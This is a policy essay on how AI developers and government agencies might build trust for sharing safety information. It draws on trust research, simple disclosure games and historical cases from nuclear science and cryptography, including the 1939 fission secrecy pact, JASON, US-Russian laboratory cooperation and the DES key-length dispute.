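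Integrity means that the other party keeps to principles you find acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. The boss is predictable, but employees learn to keep bad news to themselves. A developer might likewise withhold information from an agency that answered every disclosure with a restriction. An agency may doubt a company that warns of catastrophe and then releases the product anyway. The two sides may also reject each other's principles, as Anthropic and the Defense Department did in their dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models.

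Evidence of benevolence takes time to gather because it comes from direct experience. People can learn about integrity sooner, from others who have dealt with the same party, so integrity matters most at the start of a relationship. An agency's treatment of one company therefore affects its standing with all of them. Every other developer could see how the Commerce Department treated Anthropic in June 2026.

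People weigh their trust against the risk they see, and go ahead if the trust is greater. A good result raises their opinion of the other party and a bad one lowers it. A developer will therefore share more if the agency earns more trust or if somebody makes sharing less dangerous.

The evidence for the model comes mainly from workplaces. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees' trust in top management for 14 months. Trust rose after their employer introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and the three factors explained the connection between their view of the system and their trust. In 2007, Jason Colquitt and colleagues pooled many such studies and also found that the three factors predict trust. But employees and managers share an employer, unlike a developer and an agency. Mayer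 and colleagues also designed the model to explain one particular party's trust in another, not how mutual trust develops.

### A single disclosure

A simple game shows why good intentions may not be enough. A developer finds something worrying in a model and can share it with an agency or withhold it. If the developer shares it, the agency can honour that trust or exploit it, for example by punishing the developer for what it revealed. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

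| What happens | Developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares, agency honours | 3 | 3 |
| Developer shares, agency exploits | −5 | 5 |
| Developer withholds | 0 | 0 |

If the developer and the agency deal with each other only once, then after the developer shares information, the agency gets 5 from exploiting it and 3 from honouring the confidence, so it exploits it. The developer expects this and withholds the information. Both get 0, although each would have got 3 if the developer had shared and the agency had honoured the confidence.

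In practice the developer will not be certain what the agency will do. If *p* is the chance that the agency honours the confidence, sharing is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to the developer on average. This is more than 0 only when *p* is above 0.625, so the developer has to think the agency is noticeably more likely to honour the confidence than break it.

If a safe harbour cuts the developer's loss from 5 to 1, sharing is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive as long as *p* is above 0.25. The developer could then sensibly share even if it thought the agency would probably let it down.

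This doesn't change the agency's incentive to exploit the information. If the agency still gains 5 from doing so and the developer knows it, the developer will withhold the information to avoid even a loss of 1. A better safe harbour would also reduce the agency's gain, for example by barring regulators from using the disclosure as evidence. If exploitation were then worth only 2 to the agency, it would do better to honour the confidence even in a single encounter.

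Aviation offers some support for this reasoning. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust the body that could suspend their licences. The following year the regulator handed the reporting system to NASA, which removes names from the reports and has no power to punish anyone. The regulator also agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations if pilots reported them promptly. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year. However, nobody ran a comparison that would separate the effect of the waiver from that of NASA's involvement, and pilots who report their mistakes don't give away trade secrets, as AI developers might.

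A government can also reward companies for taking part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies should receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If the protection were worth 2 to a developer however the agency behaved, sharing would bring it 5 or −3, and the required *p* would fall from 0.625 to 0.375. Nobody has tested this proposal. People harmed by misuse of a model could also lose a way to claim compensation, a drawback that the game leaves out.

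But legal protection may do little to create trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that when strict controls govern someone's behaviour, other people tend to attribute good conduct to the controls. If an agency keeps a developer's information confidential because the law requires it, the developer learns little about what the agency would do in a case the law did not foresee. An engineer's call about a model behaving strangely, before anyone has written a report, could easily be such a case. Mayer and colleagues left open how far cooperation that begins for outside reasons later turns into trust.

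### Dealing with each other again

The agency has more reason to behave well if it expects further disclosures. Suppose the developer has something to share every year, but stops sharing for good the first time the agency exploits it. The agency's discount factor, *δ*, measures how much it values future benefits. If *δ* is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% as much to the agency as the same benefit today.

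An agency that always honours the confidence receives 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*). An agency that exploits the first disclosure gets 5 and then nothing. Honouring is at least as good when 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5, or *δ* ≥ 0.4. This is a modest requirement, since an agency could value next year at less than half of this year and still keep its word.

New leaders may end the arrangement, though. If the chance of this is *q* each year, the agency gets next year's benefit only with probability 1 − *q*, and the condition becomes *δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.4. Cooperation is then rational for *q* up to about 56% if *δ* is 0.9, but only up to 20% if *δ* is 0.5. An official who is leaving next month and does not care what happens afterwards has the same incentives as someone playing the game only once.

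These results assume that the developer always notices a breach, which is optimistic when the agency works in secret. If the developer notices only one breach in ten, the agency can expect to commit several breaches before it loses anything, and the *δ* needed rises from 0.4 to about 0.87. Audits by an inspector general, or a duty to tell companies how officials have used their information, would make breaches easier to discover.

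Some disclosures are also much more tempting than others. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, an intelligence agency could help repair it or keep it for spying. If keeping it were worth 20 to the agency instead of 5, honouring the developer's wishes would require *δ*(1 − *q*) to be at least 0.85. An agency with a *δ* of 0.9 would then tolerate a yearly chance of collapse of only about 6%. Years of good conduct over minor matters are therefore weak evidence of how an agency will treat the most valuable secrets. The developer could reduce the temptation by telling the software's maker at the same time, since a flaw about to be repaired is worth less to a spy.

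A developer's threat to stop sharing information is credible. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that if the British or American testing institute mishandled company information or shared it too widely, companies might withhold more unless the law compelled them to share. Even a legal power to demand information might not fully replace cooperation, because an institute may not know what to ask for. But a company that stopped all sharing after one leak would lose any warnings the agency had been giving it in return. A threat to pause sharing until the agency had dealt with the leak might be more credible, but it would deter less.

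### Signals and small steps

The game so far has one kind of agency, but in reality a developer may not know whether it faces officials who want a lasting partnership or officials who want one useful secret. Both will say they want a partnership, so their statements prove little. A costly signal is an action that only a trustworthy party would be willing to take.

With the numbers above, an agency that plans to exploit the first disclosure stands to gain 5, while one that plans to honour every disclosure stands to gain 30 over time if *δ* is 0.9. A gesture that lowers an agency's payoff by between 5 and 30 is therefore worth making only if the agency intends to keep its word. For example, it might declassify some useful intelligence before asking for anything, or sign a binding rule that keeps voluntary reports away from enforcement officials. A developer could signal its own intentions by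 giving government testers early access to an unreleased model, even though this might delay the launch.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea for rival states. In his model, each state is either benign, preferring cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, preferring exploitation. Neither knows which kind the other is. They meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can vary. If those stakes are trivial, a hostile state will cooperate to set up a more profitable betrayal later. If they are very high, even a benign state will not risk cooperating. In a range between the two, only benign states cooperate, so a state that cooperates shows that it is benign. Kydd concluded that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other at first.

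In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each player knew whether he or she was benign or hostile, but knew only the probability that the partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much.

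Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range, as Kydd had predicted. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. But initial distrust reduced cooperation far more than Kydd's theory predicted. When the chance of a benign partner was only one in three, 60 to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at middling stakes.

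Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, which makes that failure rate more worrying. But their players could not talk to each other and met a randomly chosen partner each time. Companies and agencies can explain themselves and build a reputation, so they might do better. The experiment supports Kydd's mechanism but gives good reason to doubt his claim that it works from any starting point. For AI, this is a reason for developers and agencies to start building trust before a quarrel makes each side think the other is less likely to be trustworthy.

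Kydd's result also bears on what a developer should share first. In a paper about what the two institutes should share with their foreign counterparts, Thurnherr sorts information into tiers. Evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident are safe to share. Test results for models already on sale need more care. Results for unreleased models and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies are the most sensitive. A developer could work up through similar tiers with an agency. On Kydd's reasoning, it would learn more about the agency by starting with information whose loss would hurt it but not ruin it. It would learn almost nothing from sharing the safest material, because even an untrustworthy agency has no reason to abuse a definition.

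The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a related method in 1962 as a way out of the Cold War. One side announces a series of small concessions in advance and carries them out on schedule, whether or not the other side responds. It invites the other side to reciprocate, makes each step easy to verify and keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps are larger. Osgood wanted the first steps to involve little danger, while Kydd argues that a step that risks too little has no value as a signal. A series that starts with small steps and moves to riskier ones can meet both requirements.

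The usual example is 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this as a real-life trial of Osgood's method, and laboratory games in the following decade mostly found that announced concessions increased cooperation. The history is hard to interpret, because the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had badly frightened both governments, and they might have reached an agreement anyway. The method clearly failed when the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Americans continued testing, and the Soviets resumed in 1987. An agency that shared a few warnings in the hope of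 candour in return could likewise find that the developer does not reciprocate.

### Why companies hold back even from an honest partner

A developer that trusts the agency completely may still share too little, because the agency will pass warnings to other companies, some of them competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists the reasons companies give for keeping quiet about cyberattacks, which include fears of breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping competitors, and damaging their sales or share price. Competitors can also use the information without sharing any in return, which economists call free riding. Congress addressed some of the legal worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but such a law cannot remove the commercial ones.

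Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model free riding between two firms mathematically. Each firm spends money to reduce its chance of a breach and benefits from whatever knowledge the other shares. If an outside body could enforce sharing, both firms would be better off. Suppose each would spend $10 million alone, and both share half of what they learn. In the simplest version of the model, each firm then spends about $6.7 million and is exactly as safe as before.

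If one firm stops sharing and the other continues, the silent firm needs to spend only $5 million, while its partner's spending goes back up to $10 million. The silent firm gains because it still receives half of its partner's research, and its partner now does more. The partner gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues find that when each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. They also show that enforced sharing does not always improve security. In one numerical example, a firm cut its spending so much that its chance of a breach rose slightly, although its total costs fell.

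Their remedy is to charge each firm for the losses that other members suffer and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then care about the others' breaches as if they were its own. This would require knowing what every breach cost and what it would have cost under perfect cooperation, which is hard to work out for credit-card theft and probably impossible for a stolen AI model. More simply, an agency could give its best intelligence only to firms that contribute, but an attacker would then benefit if a firm that hadn't contributed went unwarned.

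*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) finds that firms share more security information when they compete more closely. In its model, customers buy more when they know that the industry is cooperating on security, and this extra demand makes firms less inclined to undercut one another on price. Firms with very similar products gain most from avoiding a price war, so they share more.

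Sharing information can hurt a firm competitively in two other ways. First, the information may leak and frighten customers away. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, ended its relationship with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting software flaws, saying that CERT had passed its findings to outsiders, including potential competitors. Second, the information can reduce a rival's cost for each additional sale, which lets the rival lower its prices. Even under favourable assumptions, firms in the model share less than would maximise their joint profits, and fall even further short of what would be best for society.

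It is uncertain which of these effects is stronger among AI developers. Their products are close substitutes, and a disaster at one company could bring public anger and new rules for all of them, so they all benefit from a warning that prevents a disaster. But knowing how a model fails can also help a competitor build a better one, which makes sharing this information riskier for a developer than sharing information about firewalls. Ball adds that direct exchanges between AI companies could break antitrust law, and sees this as a reason for the government or a private body to act as an intermediary.

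Both economic models involve just two firms, and neither was fitted to data. The prediction that firms will share nothing is clearly too strong, since companies do exchange threat information, including through the Frontier Model Forum. They may do so partly because they deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that never contributes can expect its peers to stop helping it. The models more convincingly explain why companies share less than they could, and why an honest agency would not solve the problem by itself.

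### Divided agencies and departing staff

All of these models treat an agency as a single actor that decides whether to keep its word, but real governments are divided. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the order to Anthropic. An official in one office can keep a confidence while another office exploits it. If five offices see a disclosure and each has an independent 90% chance of honouring it, the chance that all five do is only 59%, below the 62.5% that the developer needs in the game. A developer should therefore care a good deal about who else will read its report, and an agency that can limit the readers has something valuable to offer.

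Companies are divided internally too. A safety researcher may want to tell the government about a dangerous result while the company's lawyers want to wait, so an agency that trusts the researcher may still be surprised by what the company does.

Trust can also exist between individuals rather than institutions. According to Wiglaf Journal's *Trust and Business Relationships*, research by Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone on companies that trade with one another found that trust between individuals was distinct from trust between their organisations. By Katrina Mulligan's account, OpenAI's early conversations with the government took place because particular employees started them, which suggests that much of the trust there was personal. Such trust can form quickly, but it disappears when one of the two people changes jobs. Institutions can change too. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned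 the US AI Safety Institute, which had signed agreements with developers in 2024, into CAISI and gave it a new mission. Written terms can survive such a change, but the new officials still have to show that they will keep to them. Losing any one person would do less damage if several people on each side knew one another and were replaced at different times.

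## How did nuclear scientists build channels to governments and to their rivals?

Early in 1939, a few physicists in New York and Paris were learning that uranium might power a bomb, and no government had yet taken an interest. They tried to keep the discovery from Nazi Germany. This was the first of several arrangements that nuclear scientists made over the next 75 years with one another, their own governments and scientists in rival states.

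### The fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about atomic bombs since 1933, when he thought of a chain reaction in which one particle breaks up an atomic nucleus and releases more particles, which break up other nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would never work, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had patented it.

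In December 1938 chemists in Germany split the uranium nucleus. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons, and Szilard, by then in New York, wanted nobody to publish how many were released. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration* (1969), Szilard recalled suggesting that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard wanted to prepare for it.

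By mid-March the Columbia group had estimated that each split released about two neutrons, which was barely enough to sustain a chain reaction. German troops then occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Physicists in Britain and at a competing laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate.

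Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. Publishing first would also make it easier to raise money for nuclear power. The French expected privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken American news release had convinced them that the important facts were already public. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain read it and alerted their governments.

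A similar plan succeeded in 1940. The US government had set up a uranium committee, partly at Szilard's urging, but it did very little. In April, an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged this through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who reviewed them by mail. The committee cleared the harmless papers and showed the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official history of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Within weeks, Breit's committee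 controlled everything American journals printed about fission, without any official having taken part.

Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked a year earlier. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed the plan six months before. Breit also held a position in a respected institution. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, so few people had to agree. (American cryptographers tried a voluntary review of their own four decades later.)

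The committee and the informal requests before it kept some valuable facts out of print. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German officials knew that very pure carbon might work and judged heavy water cheaper, which would make the secret less important. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

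### The Oppenheimer hearing

The wartime bomb project put many of these physicists under military secrecy, and after 1945 some of them stayed on as government advisers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the main scientific committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that owned the American weapons programme. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled it.

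In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and presented him with 24 allegations. Most concerned his Communist associations before and during the war, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. His lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room when the discussion turned to secret matters. The board voted two to one against him. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes a government historian as saying that the board found him "loyal and discreet but nevertheless a security risk". Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) reports that the commission upheld the decision by four to one at the end of June.

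The commission had some grounds for doubt, since Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But it already knew this when it renewed his clearance in 1947. After that, he gave advice that powerful people disliked. The board's majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, while the commissioners said they relied on his character and associations. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that honest advice might later count against them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the government had damaged its reputation for integrity with people who had never met Oppenheimer.

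At Los Alamos, the physicist Fred Ribe and 493 colleagues signed a protest in support of J. Robert Oppenheimer, at some risk to their careers, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*. The American Physical Society drafted one statement in case he kept his security clearance and another in case he lost it. Many scientists said that the decision against him would weaken experts' influence on policy.

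Nobody has counted how many scientists refused to advise the government after Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, but the best-known ones continued. Hans Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer, went on advising for decades. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of leading scientists into the White House. The decision may have done more damage by making advisers less willing to speak frankly, which is much harder to measure. Atomic Archive's *The Oppenheimer Affair* records that the Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

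### Cleared advisers outside the government

Around 1960, some 20 physicists, mostly theorists, formed a group called JASON to advise the government on secret technical problems. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes 30 to 40 members, mostly eminent academics, all with Top Secret clearances. By 2019 there were about 60 (La Jolla Light, *JASON REBORN*, 2019). Only JASON's leaders can invite new members, who may stay as long as they like. In 2011 about half the members were physicists, after the group had added biologists, computer scientists and others to work on new problems.

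JASON's members meet for about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, where officials brief them and they work in locked rooms. Government agencies propose the questions, and JASON accepts only those it can answer with equations and scientific argument. It will not advise on policy. The group once concluded that an electric gun could fire farther than ordinary artillery but that shrinking it to fit a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon cancelled the Army's programme. In 2004 members received $850 a day, roughly a tenth of what industry would have paid them.

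Small groups of government researchers do classified science and cannot send it to outside reviewers, so their mistakes can go unnoticed for years. JASON helps because its members have the clearances to check the work, and university jobs to return to if the sponsor dislikes their conclusions. Finkbeiner points out that many other Pentagon advisers come from the defence industry and that the Pentagon chooses them itself.

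But JASON depends on its sponsors for money. In about 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told it to admit three people. JASON said they did not meet its standards, and DARPA withdrew nearly half the group's budget. A more senior Pentagon office rescued it. In 2019 the Pentagon let the whole contract lapse, which became public when a congressman raised it at a hearing (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). The NNSA, which runs the nuclear weapons stockpile, stepped in with temporary funding, and Congress then directed the Pentagon to reach a new arrangement (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). Some observers suspected that JASON had been too blunt, but the Pentagon's reasons are not clear. JASON survived both times because it had supporters in Congress and other customers.

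A sponsor can also try to limit who reads the results. In March 2026 JASON completed a congressionally ordered study of how plutonium ages in American warheads. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the NNSA tried to withhold even the unclassified summary. The Union is an advocacy group that disputes the urgency of the agency's plans for new plutonium cores. The cover page of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) restricts distribution to the NNSA and its contractors, but the summary has since come out in full.

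JASON's clearest effect on policy came in 1995, when the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Some officials wanted the treaty to allow small explosions so that the weapons laboratories could check ageing warheads. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined the records of more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types. They concluded that the existing weapons were safe and reliable and that the government should concentrate on inspecting them and replacing worn parts. Tests of up to 500 tons of TNT could show whether the first stage of a warhead was starting to burn properly, but they would be useful for maintenance only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn the ban into a limit on size. Drell and colleagues also found no persuasive case for tests below four pounds of TNT.

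*The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (Garwin, 1995) describes how a study of nuclear testing reached the president's advisers. Garwin wrote the study with 13 others, four of whom had spent long careers in the weapons laboratories, so officials could not easily dismiss the group as outsiders. The chairman, Sidney Drell, briefed senior civilians, military officers and the heads of the laboratories before publication. On 4 August a senator quoted the summary out of context to support spending $50 million on very small tests, and the Energy Department released the full summary the same day. A week later President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, overruling his Pentagon advisers, as The Independent reported.

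Clinton already wanted a treaty, and France had taken the same position the day before. La Jolla Light says he based his decision partly on the JASON study, which is probably fair because it answered the main technical objection. The study did not resolve the political disagreement, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

### Meetings between rivals

In July 1957, 22 scientists and other scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting. It became the first in a regular series of Pugwash conferences. Participants spoke as individuals rather than for their governments, so they could try out ideas that a diplomat could not. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, which made them less independent but meant that someone in Moscow would probably read their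 reports.

In 1962 American and Soviet participants in Pugwash proposed placing sealed automatic stations in each other's countries to record earthquakes and explosions. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal. Pugwash still gave scientists a way to share technical work in 1995, when Garwin explained the JASON study to a workshop in London a few weeks after its release.

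Governments also sent scientists to official talks. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to decide whether a test ban could be verified. They agreed that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could detect most explosions above roughly five kilotons, if inspectors could also visit suspicious sites. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban. But American underground tests that autumn suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the Americans asked to revise the findings in January 1959, Soviet negotiators suspected them of trying to avoid a ban. The new data were real, but the Geneva experts had not agreed on a procedure for correcting their conclusions. JASON studied some of the unanswered questions, including whether an underground cavern could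 muffle a test.

Three decades later, the two governments tried measuring explosions together. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side had ratified it because they disagreed about how to check the limit. Private scientists showed they could work together before the governments did. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada* reports that an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged to monitor chemical explosions of up to 15 tons near the Nevada test site.

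The official version, the Joint Verification Experiment, consisted of one nuclear explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Teams from both countries measured each explosion, and the Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. The Nevada test cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*. The Americans favoured a system called CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the size of the explosion. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said that the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. This was the judgement of the side that preferred CORRTEX, but both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

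Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the chance to get to know American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He later ran Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, where those acquaintances proved useful.

### Laboratory to laboratory

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear weapons complex ran short of money, and Western governments feared that somebody would steal its uranium or plutonium, or hire away its scientists. Early in 1992 the directors of two Russian weapons laboratories visited American ones at the invitation of Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos. In return, Hecker went to Sarov that February, a weapons centre so secret that Soviet maps had omitted it. He later edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection of accounts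 by more than 100 participants.

The laboratories first cooperated on scientific research. Roth (2016) reports in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* that they shared work on plutonium, computer models and very strong magnetic fields, and that Los Alamos and Sarov alone produced more than 400 papers. The work interested both sides and did not require either to reveal how its weapons were built. Hecker (2016) writes in *Epilogue* that trust from this research made cooperation on security possible and that neither side compromised its secrets.

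The security work then moved faster than official diplomacy. The two governments had signed an agreement in 1993 on protecting nuclear material, but it made little progress until the US Energy Department let the laboratories deal with each other directly, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. The laboratories signed their first contracts in June 1994. Engineers improved security at one building in Moscow and set up a model security system at Sarov. Mikhailov liked the model so much that in May 1995 he had it moved to his ministry, where managers from other sites could see it.

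Over 20 years, the Energy Department spent roughly $4 billion on this work. The two sides improved protection at hundreds of sites that held hundreds of tons of nuclear material, and about 10,000 specialists took training courses. The Russian Navy eventually admitted Americans to sites where it stored warheads, on condition that they tell nobody outside their programme, including colleagues at the laboratories and officials in Washington. Roth writes that the admiral who allowed this took a great risk. The secrecy made the work possible but kept most American officials from knowing what the programme was doing.

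Russia announced in 2013 that it considered the work at its own sites essentially complete. After the conflict in Ukraine began in 2014, the United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reports that Russian officials told American officials that December that they would accept no more help with nuclear security. In Hecker's account, each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favour, though both needed all of it. The friendships outlasted the programme, and in 2018 Russian veterans of the 1988 experiment wrote to Hecker to mark its anniversary, which both governments ignored, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

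### How much credit the channels deserve

Hecker points out that the disasters the West feared in the 1990s didn't happen. Nobody stole a Russian warhead, and little material or expertise leaked out. The material that did get out included 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Czech police seized in Prague in 1994. Roth believes that the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be significantly higher without the programme. That seems likely, since locks, cameras and inventories make theft harder, but nobody can say how many thefts they prevented. Russian guards and scientists also stayed at their posts through months of unpaid wages, and the Russian government later paid for many improvements itself. Most of the evidence comes from people who took part in the programme and wanted it to continue.

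Historians also disagree about how much credit the Cold War channels deserve. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists changed Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Sceptics reply that Soviet leaders listened to such advice when it suited them. The 1988 experiment supports both views. The scientists solved a technical problem that had held up a treaty for 14 years, but only after Mikhail Gorbachev had decided he wanted one.

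Several of these successes depended on state control of nuclear weapons. Evangelista observes that outsiders found it hard to reach anyone in the Soviet system, but that an idea that reached the top could quickly become policy. Hecker and his Russian counterparts ran government institutions that did not compete for customers. Nuclear material is also easier to control than software, because a guard can weigh plutonium and lock it up, while a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place.

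JASON could study warheads because the agencies that hired it owned the warheads and the records of every test. A similar group for AI would need information that belongs to companies, and could get it only with their consent or a legal power to demand it. The group would also have to find members with no financial stake in its findings, which is harder when AI companies employ or fund so many experts.

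The 1939 moratorium is the closest parallel to AI, because no state yet owned the technology and the scientists were competing for credit and money. Breit's solution would be hard to copy, since AI developers can publish on their own websites and sell access to a model without an editor's approval. His promise to protect authors' claims to their discoveries would also mean less to a company whose main reward comes from sales.

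State control also made the channels easy to close. Two governments ended most of the laboratory programme within a year, although scientists on both sides wanted to continue. A dispute between one AI developer and one agency need not stop other developers and agencies from talking, as long as each has its own agreements and contacts.

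## How did academic cryptographers and the NSA learn to deal with each other?

Until the 1970s the NSA employed most of the Americans who were good at making or breaking codes. The agency's two jobs conflict, because reading foreign communications is easier when other people's codes are weak, but protecting American communications requires strong codes. When banks and universities took up cryptography (the design of codes), they could not tell which job the agency's advice was meant to serve.

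### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that worked on the problem, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that a thief who tapped an unprotected line could copy the message that released money and send it repeatedly. The National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department body now called NIST, wanted a code that government offices and private firms could both use. It relied on the NSA to judge the candidates, and in 1977 it adopted a modified IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

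Critics first objected to the length of the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, while DES has a 56-bit key. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie argued that an intelligence agency could afford a machine to try every possible 56-bit key.

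The critics also distrusted the design's eight substitution tables, or S-boxes. DES passes a message through these tables 16 times, and each table replaces six bits with four. IBM had taken advice from the NSA and did not explain how it had filled in the tables, so many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden flaw that would let the agency read messages.

In a 1979 speech the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge that his agency had weakened DES "totally false". Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) uses a declassified NSA history to show that this was misleading. The agency had asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find than a 56-bit one. The critics were therefore right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than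 $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

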